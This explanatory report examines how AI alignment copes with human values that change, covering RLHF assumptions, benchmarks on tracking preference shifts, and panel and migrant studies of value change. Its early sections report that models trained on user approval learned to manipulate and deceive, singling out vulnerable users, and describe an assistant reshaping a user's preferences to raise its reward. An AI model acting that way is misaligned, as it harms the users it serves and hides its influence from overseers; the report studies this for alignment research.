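# Aligning AI to human values that technology is changing

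## Why changing values are a problem for AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Most alignment methods assume that those values stay fixed while a system learns them and acts on them. But people's values change, and AI systems are now one cause. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with a hypothetical user named Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

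There is a decent case for obeying either the earlier or the later Alice. People set rules for themselves in advance because they expect to weaken, and an assistant that drops the rule at the first craving does little to help them keep it. But an adult who changes her mind is normally entitled to have others respect that.

Carroll and colleagues then make the case harder to judge. Suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and in training, soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat well. The assistant therefore ignores her original wish and supports a routine of unhealthy meals. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did to her, though she might have found the same outcome horrifying when she made her first request. Is such an assistant aligned?

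### How a system learns what people want

The target of alignment is the set of preferences used to judge a system's behaviour. Even the common definition of alignment leaves this target unspecified. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of things a system might follow, which includes a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. In practice, developers have mostly settled on a target through a training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback.

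*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to respond to users' questions. They then collect human judgements, typically by showing people two answers and asking which is better, and use them to fit a reward model. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action, and an AI system is trained to maximise that number. The reward model estimates such a function from people's choices. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well.

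The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(x, a) for the score of answer a to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two answers have equal scores, each has a one-half probability of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that probability to about 73%. The formula doesn't include time, so *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) points out that a real change in preferences looks like label noise, as if some raters had made mistakes. If 80% of raters favour blunt answers over gentle ones in January and 80% favour gentle ones in June, a model fitted equally to both months gives the two styles the same score, even though most raters favoured one style in each month. Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant without a separate reward model,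 also assumes that preferences don't change over time.

Developers also treat values as fixed after they train the reward model. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes how they freeze it and optimise the language model against it, so the language model is still trained towards the judgements people held when data collection stopped. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that applied systems often similarly rely on judgements collected in a single session.

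Developers now also generate training data from written specifications and constitutions, though Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) say in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback still plays a central role. Like human feedback, a written constitution reflects values at the time it was produced.

A deeper objection is that raters do not report their own preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) observes that they mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, which is a judgement about how an assistant ought to behave. The paper proposes making such standards the target of alignment. This fairly corrects loose talk about learning what humans want, but it does not solve the problem Alice raises. Standards of helpfulness can also shift, and the paper accepts that an assistant must still learn the preferences of the person it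 is helping. It also concedes that fixed preferences are a reasonable assumption over short timescales, where the wider social setting hardly matters. That seems right for a single recipe, but not for an assistant that remembers Alice for years.

### Value, preference and norm

Alice's eating can illustrate three terms that are easy to confuse. A value is a general and fairly lasting priority that guides choices across situations. In his theory of basic values, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz adds that people rank their values by importance and that this ranking guides action when values compete (Schwartz, 2022). Alice values both her health and pleasure, and the two often conflict at dinner.

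A preference is a ranking of particular options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparison. For example, Alice prefers lentil soup to a burger tonight. A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow. The encyclopedia's entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) explains that social pressure keeps such rules in place. In Alice's family, guests are expected to eat what the host has cooked, and relatives criticize anyone who brings her own salad.

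Any of the three can change while the others stay the same. If a doctor tells Alice that her blood tests are back to normal, she may start to prefer the burger even though she values her health as much as ever. If she eats one at her aunt's table, she may be doing so only because of the family norm. Her values have changed only if she now ranks pleasure above health more generally, so that the change also shows in how she sleeps, drinks and exercises.

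Alice's two requests may not conflict in the way they seem to. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and commitments of identity up to abstract values, with several layers active at once. It cites the well-documented tendency to plan on waiting for a larger, later reward while both options are distant, then to take the immediate one as the moment of choice approaches. Alice could have made both requests without her values changing, but her assistant has only the requests to judge by.

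### Keeping up with people, and changing them

Alice's story combines two problems. One is that her values may change for reasons unrelated to the assistant, which must then keep up. Kanwal and Tran collect many everyday causes: people's priorities shift as they age, scarcity draws attention to urgent needs, and choosing an option can make it more attractive. Slower causes affect whole generations. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) draws on the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's finding that scarcity in a person's formative years favours conformity and security, while stability leaves more room for autonomy and self-expression.

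*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models keep up with a user's changing preferences, and the models did badly. The test uses six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Occasionally a life event changes some of a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. For example, one user enjoys Socratic discussion but wants direct frameworks after becoming a chief executive. The model must choose which of five replies suits the user now. Where a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference. All 25 models chose this outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong replies. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5 from late 2025, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

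Those scores are lower than they would otherwise be, because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the history. That selection does not so easily explain the models' tendency to give the old answer. When the researchers added one sentence stating the change, the accuracy of two of the newest models rose by 11 to 22 points. These models had missed that a life event had made an earlier statement out of date.

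To make the simulated lives realistic, the same team followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Participants named an experience they had planned, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings, between two and five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. That is a lot of change in two weeks. However, some of it may reflect inconsistent rating, and these were everyday preferences, so the figure cannot be used to estimate how fast values change.

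The other problem is that the system may do the moving. Großmann calls this performative target shift: an AI system's actions influence the preferences and values by which people later evaluate it. An assistant that earns reward for Alice's satisfaction can score well by bringing her what she wants. It can also score well by getting her to want what is easy to bring. An ordinary reward function does not distinguish between these routes, and the system needs no ill will to end up on the second one, since training reinforces whatever raised the score. (A formal model makes precise when an objective rewards such influence.)

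In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, so the manipulation would barely show in an average over all users.

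Evidence from real use is less stark. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common severe kind, the potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues measured only the potential for distortion and mostly could not observe what users did afterwards, and they acknowledge that people may simply like to defer. Even so, a developer who trained a model on that approval alone would be rewarding conversations with more potential for distortion. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a preregistered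 experiment with 200 adults, reports that talking with a chatbot temporarily shifted people's value priorities.

The obvious remedies conflict. An assistant that quickly updates its estimate of Alice's preferences will keep up with her, but it will also accept as hers any preference it has produced. If it holds to her first request instead, it gains less by influencing her, but it will keep refusing her burgers even though she may have changed her mind for good reasons. The assistant cannot tell from its records whether it produced her new preference or she had good reasons for the change, because she would order fast food and seem content either way. To tell the difference, one would have to know how her preferences would have developed without the assistant, and whether its influence was legitimate.

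### Three candidate targets

Whoever builds Alice's assistant has to decide which of her preferences count, and a builder who never considers the question decides it by default. The simplest choice is her current preferences. "Current" can mean the preferences she held on the day she set up the assistant, in which case it refuses to order the fast food tonight and will still refuse next year. Or the assistant can keep updating its record to match her latest wishes, in which case it places the order.

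A builder could instead look ahead to Alice's adapted preferences, the ones she will hold after living with a change, whatever caused it. Carroll and colleagues present the rationale that people's wants and evaluations generally become more refined with time, so people can best judge a course of events afterwards. If Alice has grown used to eating without guilt, she is satisfied and thinks the soothing assistant did well. But if her assistant had held firm for a year, she might have come to like lentils and might be just as glad of the refusals.

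Reflectively stable preferences are those that Alice would keep after full information and careful reflection, even if she never does that reflecting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how a system might infer what people would want if they were better informed, or would come to want if they thought harder about what they value. In Alice's case, the system would estimate what she would conclude if she understood her actual medical risk, remembered how she usually feels the next morning, and knew that the assistant had been calming her worries. She might settle on a burger every other Friday, which differs from both of her requests.

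### Why evidence about migrants matters

Choosing among these candidates depends partly on how fast people's values change when their surroundings do, and whether those values settle afterwards. Conversational assistants have been in wide use only since late 2022, too short a time for anyone to have watched values form and settle around them. Migrants are the best-studied people whose surrounding norms changed quickly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who enters a community has to work out its norms, whom they apply to and what happens to those who break them. Adult migrants do this with values already formed in the culture they came from (the heritage culture) while living in the one they have entered (the host culture). Psychologists call the resulting change in values, habits or identity acculturation. Researchers can often date its beginning to the month, and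 can compare migrants both with people who stayed behind and with people born in the new country.

The comparison between migrants and AI users is imperfect. Many migrants chose to go, and they changed language, work and neighbours all at once, whereas someone with a new assistant changes none of these. A host society also puts pressure on newcomers without modelling each person and adjusting every message to win their approval. Migrants can therefore show how quickly values follow a change of surroundings, but they are a weaker guide to the effects of an AI trained to please its users.

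## Telling a change of values from noise and from learning

Suppose Alice's assistant asks her on the first of every month whether it should plan her dinners mainly for health or mainly for enjoyment. She answers "health" in January and February and "enjoyment" in March. Her values may have changed, but there are at least three other explanations.

She may have given an inconsistent answer because she was tired, misread the question or hardly cared which option she picked. Her beliefs about the facts may have changed, because her doctor told her in late February that her blood tests were normal. Or she may be thinking mostly about pleasure because her sister is staying with her until the end of April. A change of values would last and would also show in the rest of her life. Her later answers can only partly distinguish these cases.

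| Why the March answer differs | April | May | June | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent answer | health | health | health | Nothing |
| New belief about the facts | enjoyment | enjoyment | enjoyment | Only choices that depend on her test results |
| Pleasure active during the visit | enjoyment | health | health | Other choices, until her sister leaves |
| Lasting change in the order of her values | enjoyment | enjoyment | enjoyment | How she sleeps, drinks and exercises |

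A change in her beliefs and a change in how she ranks her values produce the same answers month after month, so asking about dinners more often will not show which one changed. The assistant would have to ask about other parts of her life or wait for the facts to change back. If her next blood tests are bad and she goes back to answering "health", she probably ranked health first all along.

### Schwartz's circle of values

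To detect a change in how someone ranks their values, a researcher needs a list of values and a way to measure their ranking. Psychologists most often take both from Schwartz, who in *Basic Human Values* derives ten values from people's biological needs, their need to coordinate with one another, and what groups need to survive. The theory arranges the values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence, and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), which is next to self-direction.

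Values next to each other on the circle express similar motivations, so one action can often serve both. Values on opposite sides conflict. For example, pursuing novelty tends to undermine traditions, and pursuing personal success may get in the way of helping others. Samples from 67 nations fit this arrangement, although people differ widely in which values they put first.

The circle offers a rough check on whether an apparent change is real. Schwartz cites research in which people whose jobs gave them freedom of choice came to care more about self-direction and less about conformity, which lies opposite it on the circle. If Alice's values have really moved towards pleasure, her interest in novelty should probably have risen too, and her attachment to tradition fallen. A jump in one value alone looks more like noise. Still, some answers that fit the circle badly may come from a person whose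 values are changing, at least among the young, so not all of them should be discarded. *Value incoherence precedes value change* found that in 13 samples of children and adolescents, a poor fit predicted later change in their values.

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares four questionnaires built on Schwartz's theory of values. The Schwartz Value Survey lists abstract terms such as "equality" and "wealth". Respondents pick their most and least important values, then rate the rest from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In the other three, all versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to them, from 0 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). For example, "It is important to her to have a good time" measures hedonism.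 The shortest version has 21 portraits, takes two to five minutes and is part of the European Social Survey. The newest has 57 and can divide the theory's circle of values into 19 narrower ones.

Most people rate most values as important, so raw ratings are a poor guide to their priorities. Researchers therefore often subtract each person's average rating from their individual ratings. If Alice rates everything one point higher this year than last, her adjusted scores stay the same, as they should. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, avoided the problem by having people choose the most and least important value from sets of five. They measured 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart, and found that the values people considered more important tended to be more stable. A reshuffle at the bottom of Alice's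 list is therefore weaker evidence that her values have really changed than a new value at the top.

Measurement error also limits what can be learned from comparing two surveys. Schwartz gives average reliabilities of about 0.6 for three of the questionnaires and 0.77 for the newest, where 1 would mean that the items for a value agree perfectly. With a reliability of 0.6, two measurements of an unchanged value would correlate at only about 0.6. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* cites an Australian study in which adults' scores two years apart correlated at 0.58 for self-direction and 0.26 for power. Measurement error alone could explain the figure for self-direction, but probably not the one for power.

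All four questionnaires leave out the situation on purpose because they are meant to measure priorities that hold across situations. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, call these general priorities value traits and distinguish them from value states, the importance a value has for someone during a particular act. To measure states, they asked 374 people seven times a day for a week what they had just been doing and how much each of nine values had mattered to them while doing it. Someone with a strong value trait doesn't always act on it, but is more sensitive to situations that call for it. Alice's value state changes during her sister's visit while her value trait stays the same. The temporary shift in priorities after talking with a chatbot, mentioned earlier, may also be a change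 in value state.

### How often people reverse a moral choice

Keswani and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five planned sessions, which were about two days apart. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the patients and facts reordered each time so that participants would not remember them. The descriptions never changed, so new information about the patients cannot explain new answers.

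On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. These figures combine reversals made minutes apart in the same session with reversals between sessions, so they don't measure how often participants' moral views changed.

Reversals can be this frequent without anyone changing their mind. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person with fixed scores still picks the lower-scoring option 6% of the time if the gap is 2.75 points, and 20% of the time if it is 1.4 points. Keswani and colleagues argue that the reversals were more than random noise, because they were more common on difficult comparisons, among participants who weighed more facts, and when people took longer to decide. The link with difficulty is weaker evidence than it seems, because they defined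 a difficult comparison as one where the patients' estimated scores were close, and close scores produce more reversals even if the scores never change.

A separate analysis gives better evidence of change. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's answers from each session and checked how often the models from different sessions agreed about new pairs of patients. Noise alone would make the models disagree, but no more for sessions far apart than for sessions close together. Agreement did fall as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was slight (−0.12).

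The researchers then divided participants at the median on both measures. The 196 people with steadier answers relied more and more on whichever fact mattered most to them. Another 55 gave unsteady answers, but the models of their decisions stayed fairly stable, and they weighed many facts throughout. The remaining 153 were unsteady on both measures. The weight they gave to each fact changed a lot between sessions, and they decided faster than the group of 55.

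This matters for any AI trained on such answers. A Bradley-Terry neural network trained on each participant's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 than for the 147 people who were steady on both measures. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, fine-tuned on everyone's pooled answers, but that model did worse than the first for every group. Among the 153, predictions also got worse with time since training in three of the four sessions tested.

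Keswani and colleagues want alignment to follow legitimate changes and ignore arbitrary ones. They call a change legitimate if, for example, it comes from reflection or greater exposure to the problem, and arbitrary if it comes from something like fatigue or wandering attention. But the people who came to rely on one favourite fact may have been tired and taken a shortcut, in which case their early answers represent them better. Or they may have worked out what they thought by making the choices, in which case their later answers do. Either history could produce exactly the same record, because a choice shows which patient someone picked but not the reason.

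The researchers therefore want systems to collect people's reasons as well. That would help, but people's accounts of their reasons are also imperfect evidence. When participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced them, those whose choices were steadiest tended to report using more facts than their choices suggested.

### Settled dispositions and active updating

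Five sessions took about eight days on average, too short a time to find out whether a change lasts. For that, sociologists use panel surveys, which put the same questions to the same people over several years. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two models of how adults answer. Write y(t) for a person's answer in survey t and v(t) for whatever pushes the answer up or down on that occasion. Then

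settled dispositions: y(t) = U + v(t)

active updating: y(t) = y(t − 1) + v(t)

U is a person's baseline, formed before the surveys began. With settled dispositions, an influence affects one answer and is gone by the next survey, while with active updating it becomes part of the starting point for every later answer.

Three surveys are enough to tell the models apart. Say Alice gives "It is important to her to have a good time" a 1 in the first survey and a 5 in the second. If her disposition is settled, each answer is an equally good clue to it, and the best forecast for the third survey is the average, 3. If she has updated, the best forecast is 5 and her first answer adds nothing. Kiley and Vaisey estimate how much weight each earlier answer deserves:

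expected y(3) = α + β[φ y(2) + (1 − φ) y(1)]

The weight φ is 0.5 if people's dispositions are settled and rises towards 1 as people actively update their views. β measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, and α is a constant.

They applied this test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the US General Social Survey, which interviewed each of three panels three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. About 40% of the questions showed no updating, and most of the others showed little. One question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, the first and second answers would have been equally likely to be the unusual one, so about half of the 257, or 129 people, should have repeated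 their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 or so people, less than 1% of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change on this question. The estimated share of people who made a lasting change did not exceed 5% on any question.

Young adults updated more on some topics. For example, signs of updating on whether most people can be trusted disappeared after age 30. People of all ages showed signs of updating on gay rights, during years when political leaders were changing their positions.

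A lasting change in people's answers need not be a change in their values. The question with the most updating asked about confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. In the panel where a new president took office between the first two interviews, φ was 0.95. Many people in that panel may have applied the same standards to a different president, much as Alice applied the same concern for her health to new test results.

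The test cannot detect a shift that moves everyone's answers the same distance in the same direction, because α absorbs the shift and φ does not change. It could therefore miss a uniform push from a widely used AI assistant. Measurement error also pulls φ towards 0.5, which makes dispositions look more settled than they are.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the comparison with a method that fits all three answers instead of only forecasting the last. They analysed the same 183 questions separately in each panel, which gave 536 datasets. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of the datasets and active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Updating fitted better in every panel for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. Gun ownership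 is a useful check on the method, because a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it. These results test the earlier conclusion under different assumptions, but they are not independent evidence, because the people and questions are the same.

Four years may be too short to detect persistent change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six long-running panels from five countries and 428 measures of attitudes, values and the like. The model gives each person a starting point and a personal trend, which allows for slow drift in one direction over many years. Lersch found persistent change as people moved through life, but it was small compared with the stable differences between people.

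Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues later tried to reconcile the two sides in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*. They point out that Lersch's model fitted best on 297 of the 428 measures, but that people moved only about 0.07 standard deviations on average in ten years. They argue that with enough people and years, researchers will detect some lasting change on almost anything, so the useful question is how much people change.

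One study split the variation in answers to 609 questions into three parts. Stable differences between people typically accounted for 55% to 70%, short-term fluctuation and measurement error for 22% to 37%, and lasting change within people for only 3% to 8%. Without the fluctuation and error, lasting change made up about 9% of the remaining variation on the median question and no more than 26% on any question.

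These percentages describe populations, so a few individuals may have changed a great deal. They also depend on treating lasting change as a straight line, so a sudden conversion that later reversed would count largely as fluctuation. Still, they imply that if an assistant updated its record after every answer, most of the changes it recorded would be fluctuation.

Many of these questions concern attitudes rather than values in the strict sense. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* tracked values in a national sample for 11 years. People who joined the study before their fifties moved towards more socially focused values, and values mostly settled after that age.

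Most people in these panels stayed in the society they already knew. Vaisey and Kiley caution that attitudes that look settled over four years may still change durably if circumstances change, though they think this is rare and mostly limited to major public events. Moving to another country may disrupt an individual's life as much as such an event.

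## How fast individuals' values change when they move to a new culture

If adults' values can change quickly, they should change when people migrate. The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because few researchers have surveyed migrants before they left home, and many have measured how attached migrants feel to each culture, or how content they are, instead of what they value.

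In 1936 the anthropologists Robert Redfield, Ralph Linton and Melville Herskovits defined acculturation as what happens when continuous first-hand contact between groups with different cultures changes the culture of one or both. By this definition, the hosts can acculturate too, and assimilation is only a phase that acculturation sometimes includes. The term has since widened, as Grigoryev, Berry and colleagues (2023) describe in *The integration hypothesis*. Researchers began applying it to individuals in the 1960s, and some no longer require first-hand contact, so they also count a teenager who takes up a foreign culture from a distance.

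### Two cultures, two scales

The psychologist John Berry (1997) described four acculturation strategies, based on whether migrants want to keep their heritage culture and whether they want contact with the wider society. People once commonly assumed instead that newcomers would eventually assimilate.

| | Wants contact with the wider society | Does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to keep the heritage culture | Integration | Separation |
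| Does not want to keep it | Assimilation | Marginalisation |

Researchers ask Berry's second question in different ways. Some ask whether migrants adopt the host culture, while Grigoryev and colleagues insist that Berry meant contact with other groups. The difference matters here because a woman from Hong Kong can work, shop and play tennis with Canadians for years without adopting any Canadian values.

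The two questions are also why most researchers now measure attachment to the heritage and host cultures on separate scales. A single scale running from one culture to the other gives the same middle score to people who feel at home in both and people who feel at home in neither. It also builds in the assumption that moving towards the new culture means moving away from the old one. *A Meta-Analysis of Acculturation and Enculturation* (2021), which pools 255 publications, supports using two scales.

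### Does integration work best?

Berry also holds that migrants who integrate adapt best, a claim psychologists call the integration hypothesis. Adaptation in this literature means feeling well and coping with work, school and daily life, so migrants can adapt well without changing their values at all.

*Revisiting the Integration Hypothesis* (Bierwiaczonek and Kunst, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.09 between integration and adaptation, based on an ordinary weighted average of results from 83 studies. This means that integration accounts for less than 1% of the differences in how well people adapt. Nguyen and Benet-Martínez had pooled the same studies in 2013 and reported a correlation of 0.50, but their figure was a counternull value, which is the effect size that the data support exactly as well as they support zero. For example, if a study finds a correlation of 0.10 that is not statistically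 significant, the counternull is 0.20, because the data support a true correlation of 0.20 as well as they support 0. Readers could easily mistake a counternull value for an average.

Even that small correlation may not mean that integration helps. Anxious people, for instance, may find it harder both to keep up two cultures and to feel well. Bierwiaczonek and Kunst therefore pooled 19 studies that followed 6,791 people over time, to see whether people's strategies predicted their later adaptation after controlling for their earlier adaptation. Most effects were close to zero. The largest was for separation, which predicted slightly worse functioning in the host society later (−0.13). Bierwiaczonek and Kunst suggest that discrimination, language barriers and social support may matter more than any individual's strategy.

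Grigoryev and colleagues, including Berry, Nguyen and Benet-Martínez, replied that this underestimates the correlation, and that the 19 studies are too few and too varied to settle what happens over time. Their criticism of the studies is fair, since nine of the samples were international students, seven were children or adolescents, and only three were adult migrants. They also cite other meta-analyses that found correlations between 0.10 and 0.20, and report better support for the hypothesis when adaptation is defined as life satisfaction or self-esteem.

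But a correlation of 0.20 would still leave 96% of the differences in adaptation unexplained. Grigoryev and colleagues add that Berry's framework describes how the parts of acculturation fit together and is not a causal theory. That makes the framework harder to refute, but it removes the main reason for advising migrants to integrate.

### Age at arrival

People who immigrated as children usually seem more at home in their new culture than people who immigrated as adults. They may have had longer to settle in, or they may have arrived at an age when a culture is easier to learn. Earlier studies could not separate these explanations because their participants were of similar ages, so those who had arrived younger had also stayed longer.

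Cheung, Chudek and Heine (2011), in *Evidence for a Sensitive Period for Acculturation*, separated the effect of age at arrival from that of time in the new country by surveying 232 immigrants from Hong Kong to Vancouver. Participants had arrived at ages 1 to 50 and had lived in Canada for 2 to 39 years. They rated their identification with each culture on a separate scale. One item on the Canadian scale was "I enjoy typical North American jokes and humor".

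Identification with Canada rose with years of residence only among people who had arrived before the age of about 14 and a half. The published coefficients give a rough formula for the rate:

change in identification with Canada per year ≈ 0.008 − 0.003 × (age at arrival − 19.5)

In the formula, 19.5 is the average age at arrival. On a nine-point scale, the formula gives a gain per decade of about half a point for people who arrived at 5 and about a quarter of a point for those who arrived at 14 and a half. For those who arrived at 30, it gives a loss of about a quarter of a point per decade, but this apparent decline among older arrivals was not statistically significant.

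The cut-off at 14 and a half is only the age at which the rate becomes too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. With more participants and the same coefficients, it would have come later. Cheung and colleagues assumed that the rate falls by the same amount with every extra year of age at arrival, so their model has no age at which the rate suddenly drops.

Identification with Chinese culture did not vary with age at arrival or years in Canada. People who had come to feel more Canadian did not feel less Chinese, a result that a single scale from Chinese to Canadian would have hidden. Vancouver's large Chinese community may partly explain this, because it makes heritage culture easy to keep up. However, an earlier study that Cheung and colleagues cite found weaker heritage identification among people who had been in Canada longer.

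Four years later the same team looked for the pattern in a broader online sample of 569 immigrants to the United States. *US Immigrants’ Patterns of Acculturation are Sensitive to Their Age* (2015) reports that immigrants were less acculturated the older they were on arrival and more acculturated the longer they had stayed, but that the rate of acculturation did not vary with age at arrival. If that is right, someone who arrives at 35 starts out less acculturated than someone who arrives at 8 but acculturates about as much each year.

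The second sample was more than twice as large and not confined to one city, so the sensitive period looks doubtful. In both studies, younger arrivals ended up closer to the host culture. But both surveyed each person only once, so a rise "with years of residence" is a difference between people who arrived at different times. Cheung and colleagues acknowledge that those who came as children may have differed from other immigrants in income, schooling or reasons for leaving.

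People can identify with a culture without sharing its values. An immigrant may laugh at North American jokes, feel thoroughly Canadian and still rank security above freedom, as before. Cheung and colleagues leave open whether other parts of acculturation change at the same rate as identification, at different rates, or one after another.

Immigrants' emotions and attitudes do not seem to change together. Jozefien De Leersnyder, Batja Mesquita and Heejung Kim, in *Where Do My Emotions Belong?* (2011), compared the emotions reported by Korean immigrants to the United States and Turkish immigrants to Belgium with the average pattern in the host population. Immigrants with more exposure to the host culture had emotional patterns closer to that average, but their attitudes towards acculturating did not predict how close they were. People's emotions may therefore become more like those of the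 host population even if they are not trying to fit in.

### Values before and after a move

The most direct way to find out whether moving changes people's values is to measure their values before and after the move. Lönnqvist, Jasinskaja-Lahti and Verkasalo did this with Ingrian Finns, people of Finnish descent whose families had lived in Russia for generations. They surveyed the migrants before they moved to Finland, then about one year and two years afterwards. Security became more important to the migrants in the first year, but the initial changes were fading by the second.

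Valuing security more did not make the migrants more like their hosts. In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues note that security is not an especially important value in Finland, and they explain the rise as a response to feeling less secure as a migrant. The rise later faded, which fits that explanation, because people who have just given up a home and a job have more reason to think about safety than they do once they have found new ones. Alice's answers during her sister's visit followed the same pattern.

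Bardi and colleagues also doubt that Ingrian Finns are a good test of how people take on a host culture, because nobody knows how much Finnish culture their families had kept in Russia. The families had probably kept little. *Identities and integration in the context of ethnic migration* reports that Soviet relocations during and after the war scattered many Ingrian Finns, who often married outside the group and came to speak only Russian. It also reports that people with Finnish roots in Russia had little contact with contemporary Finnish society for decades.

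Dropout is a more serious worry. *The mixed blessings of migration*, a related study of Ingrian Finns' well-being by Lönnqvist, Leikas and colleagues, began with 225 people at Finnish language courses in Russia but reached only 133 of them two years after the move and 85 after three. If a survey of values loses people at a similar rate, those who remain may be the ones who settled in most easily, whose sense of insecurity would pass soonest. A first survey at a language course also comes after people have decided to emigrate, so it would miss any change the decision itself caused.

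### Choosing a place that fits

Migrants may resemble their hosts because they have changed, or because they picked a country that already suited them. Bardi and colleagues call the first socialisation and the second self-selection. They looked for both in police recruits, university students, and Poles who had just arrived in Britain.

In the student study, researchers surveyed 131 psychology students and 65 business students at an English university at the start of each of their three years. From the first month, the psychology students cared more about benevolence and universalism, and less about power, than the business students did. Two years of teaching did not widen these differences. To check that the students had not changed within weeks of arriving, the researchers also surveyed applicants 8 to 11 months before their courses began and found the same differences.

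Psychology students who were considering a career in management by their third year had come to value power more. But Bardi and colleagues could not tell whether the career plans had caused this change in values or resulted from it.

The Polish study first compared values in Poland and Britain. Among people aged 20 to 40 in a large European survey, for example, respondents in Britain gave more importance to self-direction than those in Poland did. The researchers then recruited Poles soon after they reached Britain and followed them for 18 months. As in the other two groups, the newcomers' values fitted the new setting early on. The migrants, whose lives had changed the most, showed the clearest signs of moving further towards the setting's values.

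This fits Bardi and colleagues' account of why values resist change. A police officer who loves independence can enjoy it at weekends, so a new job puts little pressure on that value to change. Someone who has changed country, work, friends and language has fewer ways to live by their old priorities. Still, the Poles were first surveyed after they had arrived, so some of their early fit may be due to quick change rather than selection. The results for applicants make quick change an unlikely explanation for the students' early fit, but starting a degree course is a much smaller upheaval than moving to a new country.

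Migrants' values can also influence how much of a host culture they take up. *Basic values as a motivational framework relating individual values with acculturation strategies* (Abu-Rayya, Berry and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 456 Arab immigrants and 415 Syrian refugees. In both groups, people who gave more weight to conservation values (security, conformity and tradition) tended to favour separation or integration, the two strategies that keep the heritage culture. Among the immigrants, those more open to change leaned towards assimilation. The survey measured values and strategies at the same time, so the influence could run the other way. But if values do guide the choice of strategy, the migrants who have the most contact with a host culture are also those who were readiest to change, and the speed at which their values change is a poor guide to how fast other people's would.

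### What large surveys add

Large surveys cover far more migrants than the panels do, but they measure each person only once. Rudnev (2013), in *Value Adaptation to a New Social Environment*, used the European Social Survey to compare 11,220 people who had been born in one of 34 countries and lived in another. The country of residence mattered more for their values than the country of birth. Rudnev had expected the opposite, as would be the case if people formed their values when young and then kept them.

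Rudnev concludes that values keep changing throughout life. That may be right, but Bardi and colleagues' results suggest that people may instead have chosen countries that already suited them, which would produce the same pattern even if their values never changed. The sample also includes everyone living outside their country of birth, so some of them moved as children and grew up where they now live. Rudnev accounted for age and length of residence, but no statistical adjustment can recover what these people valued before they left.

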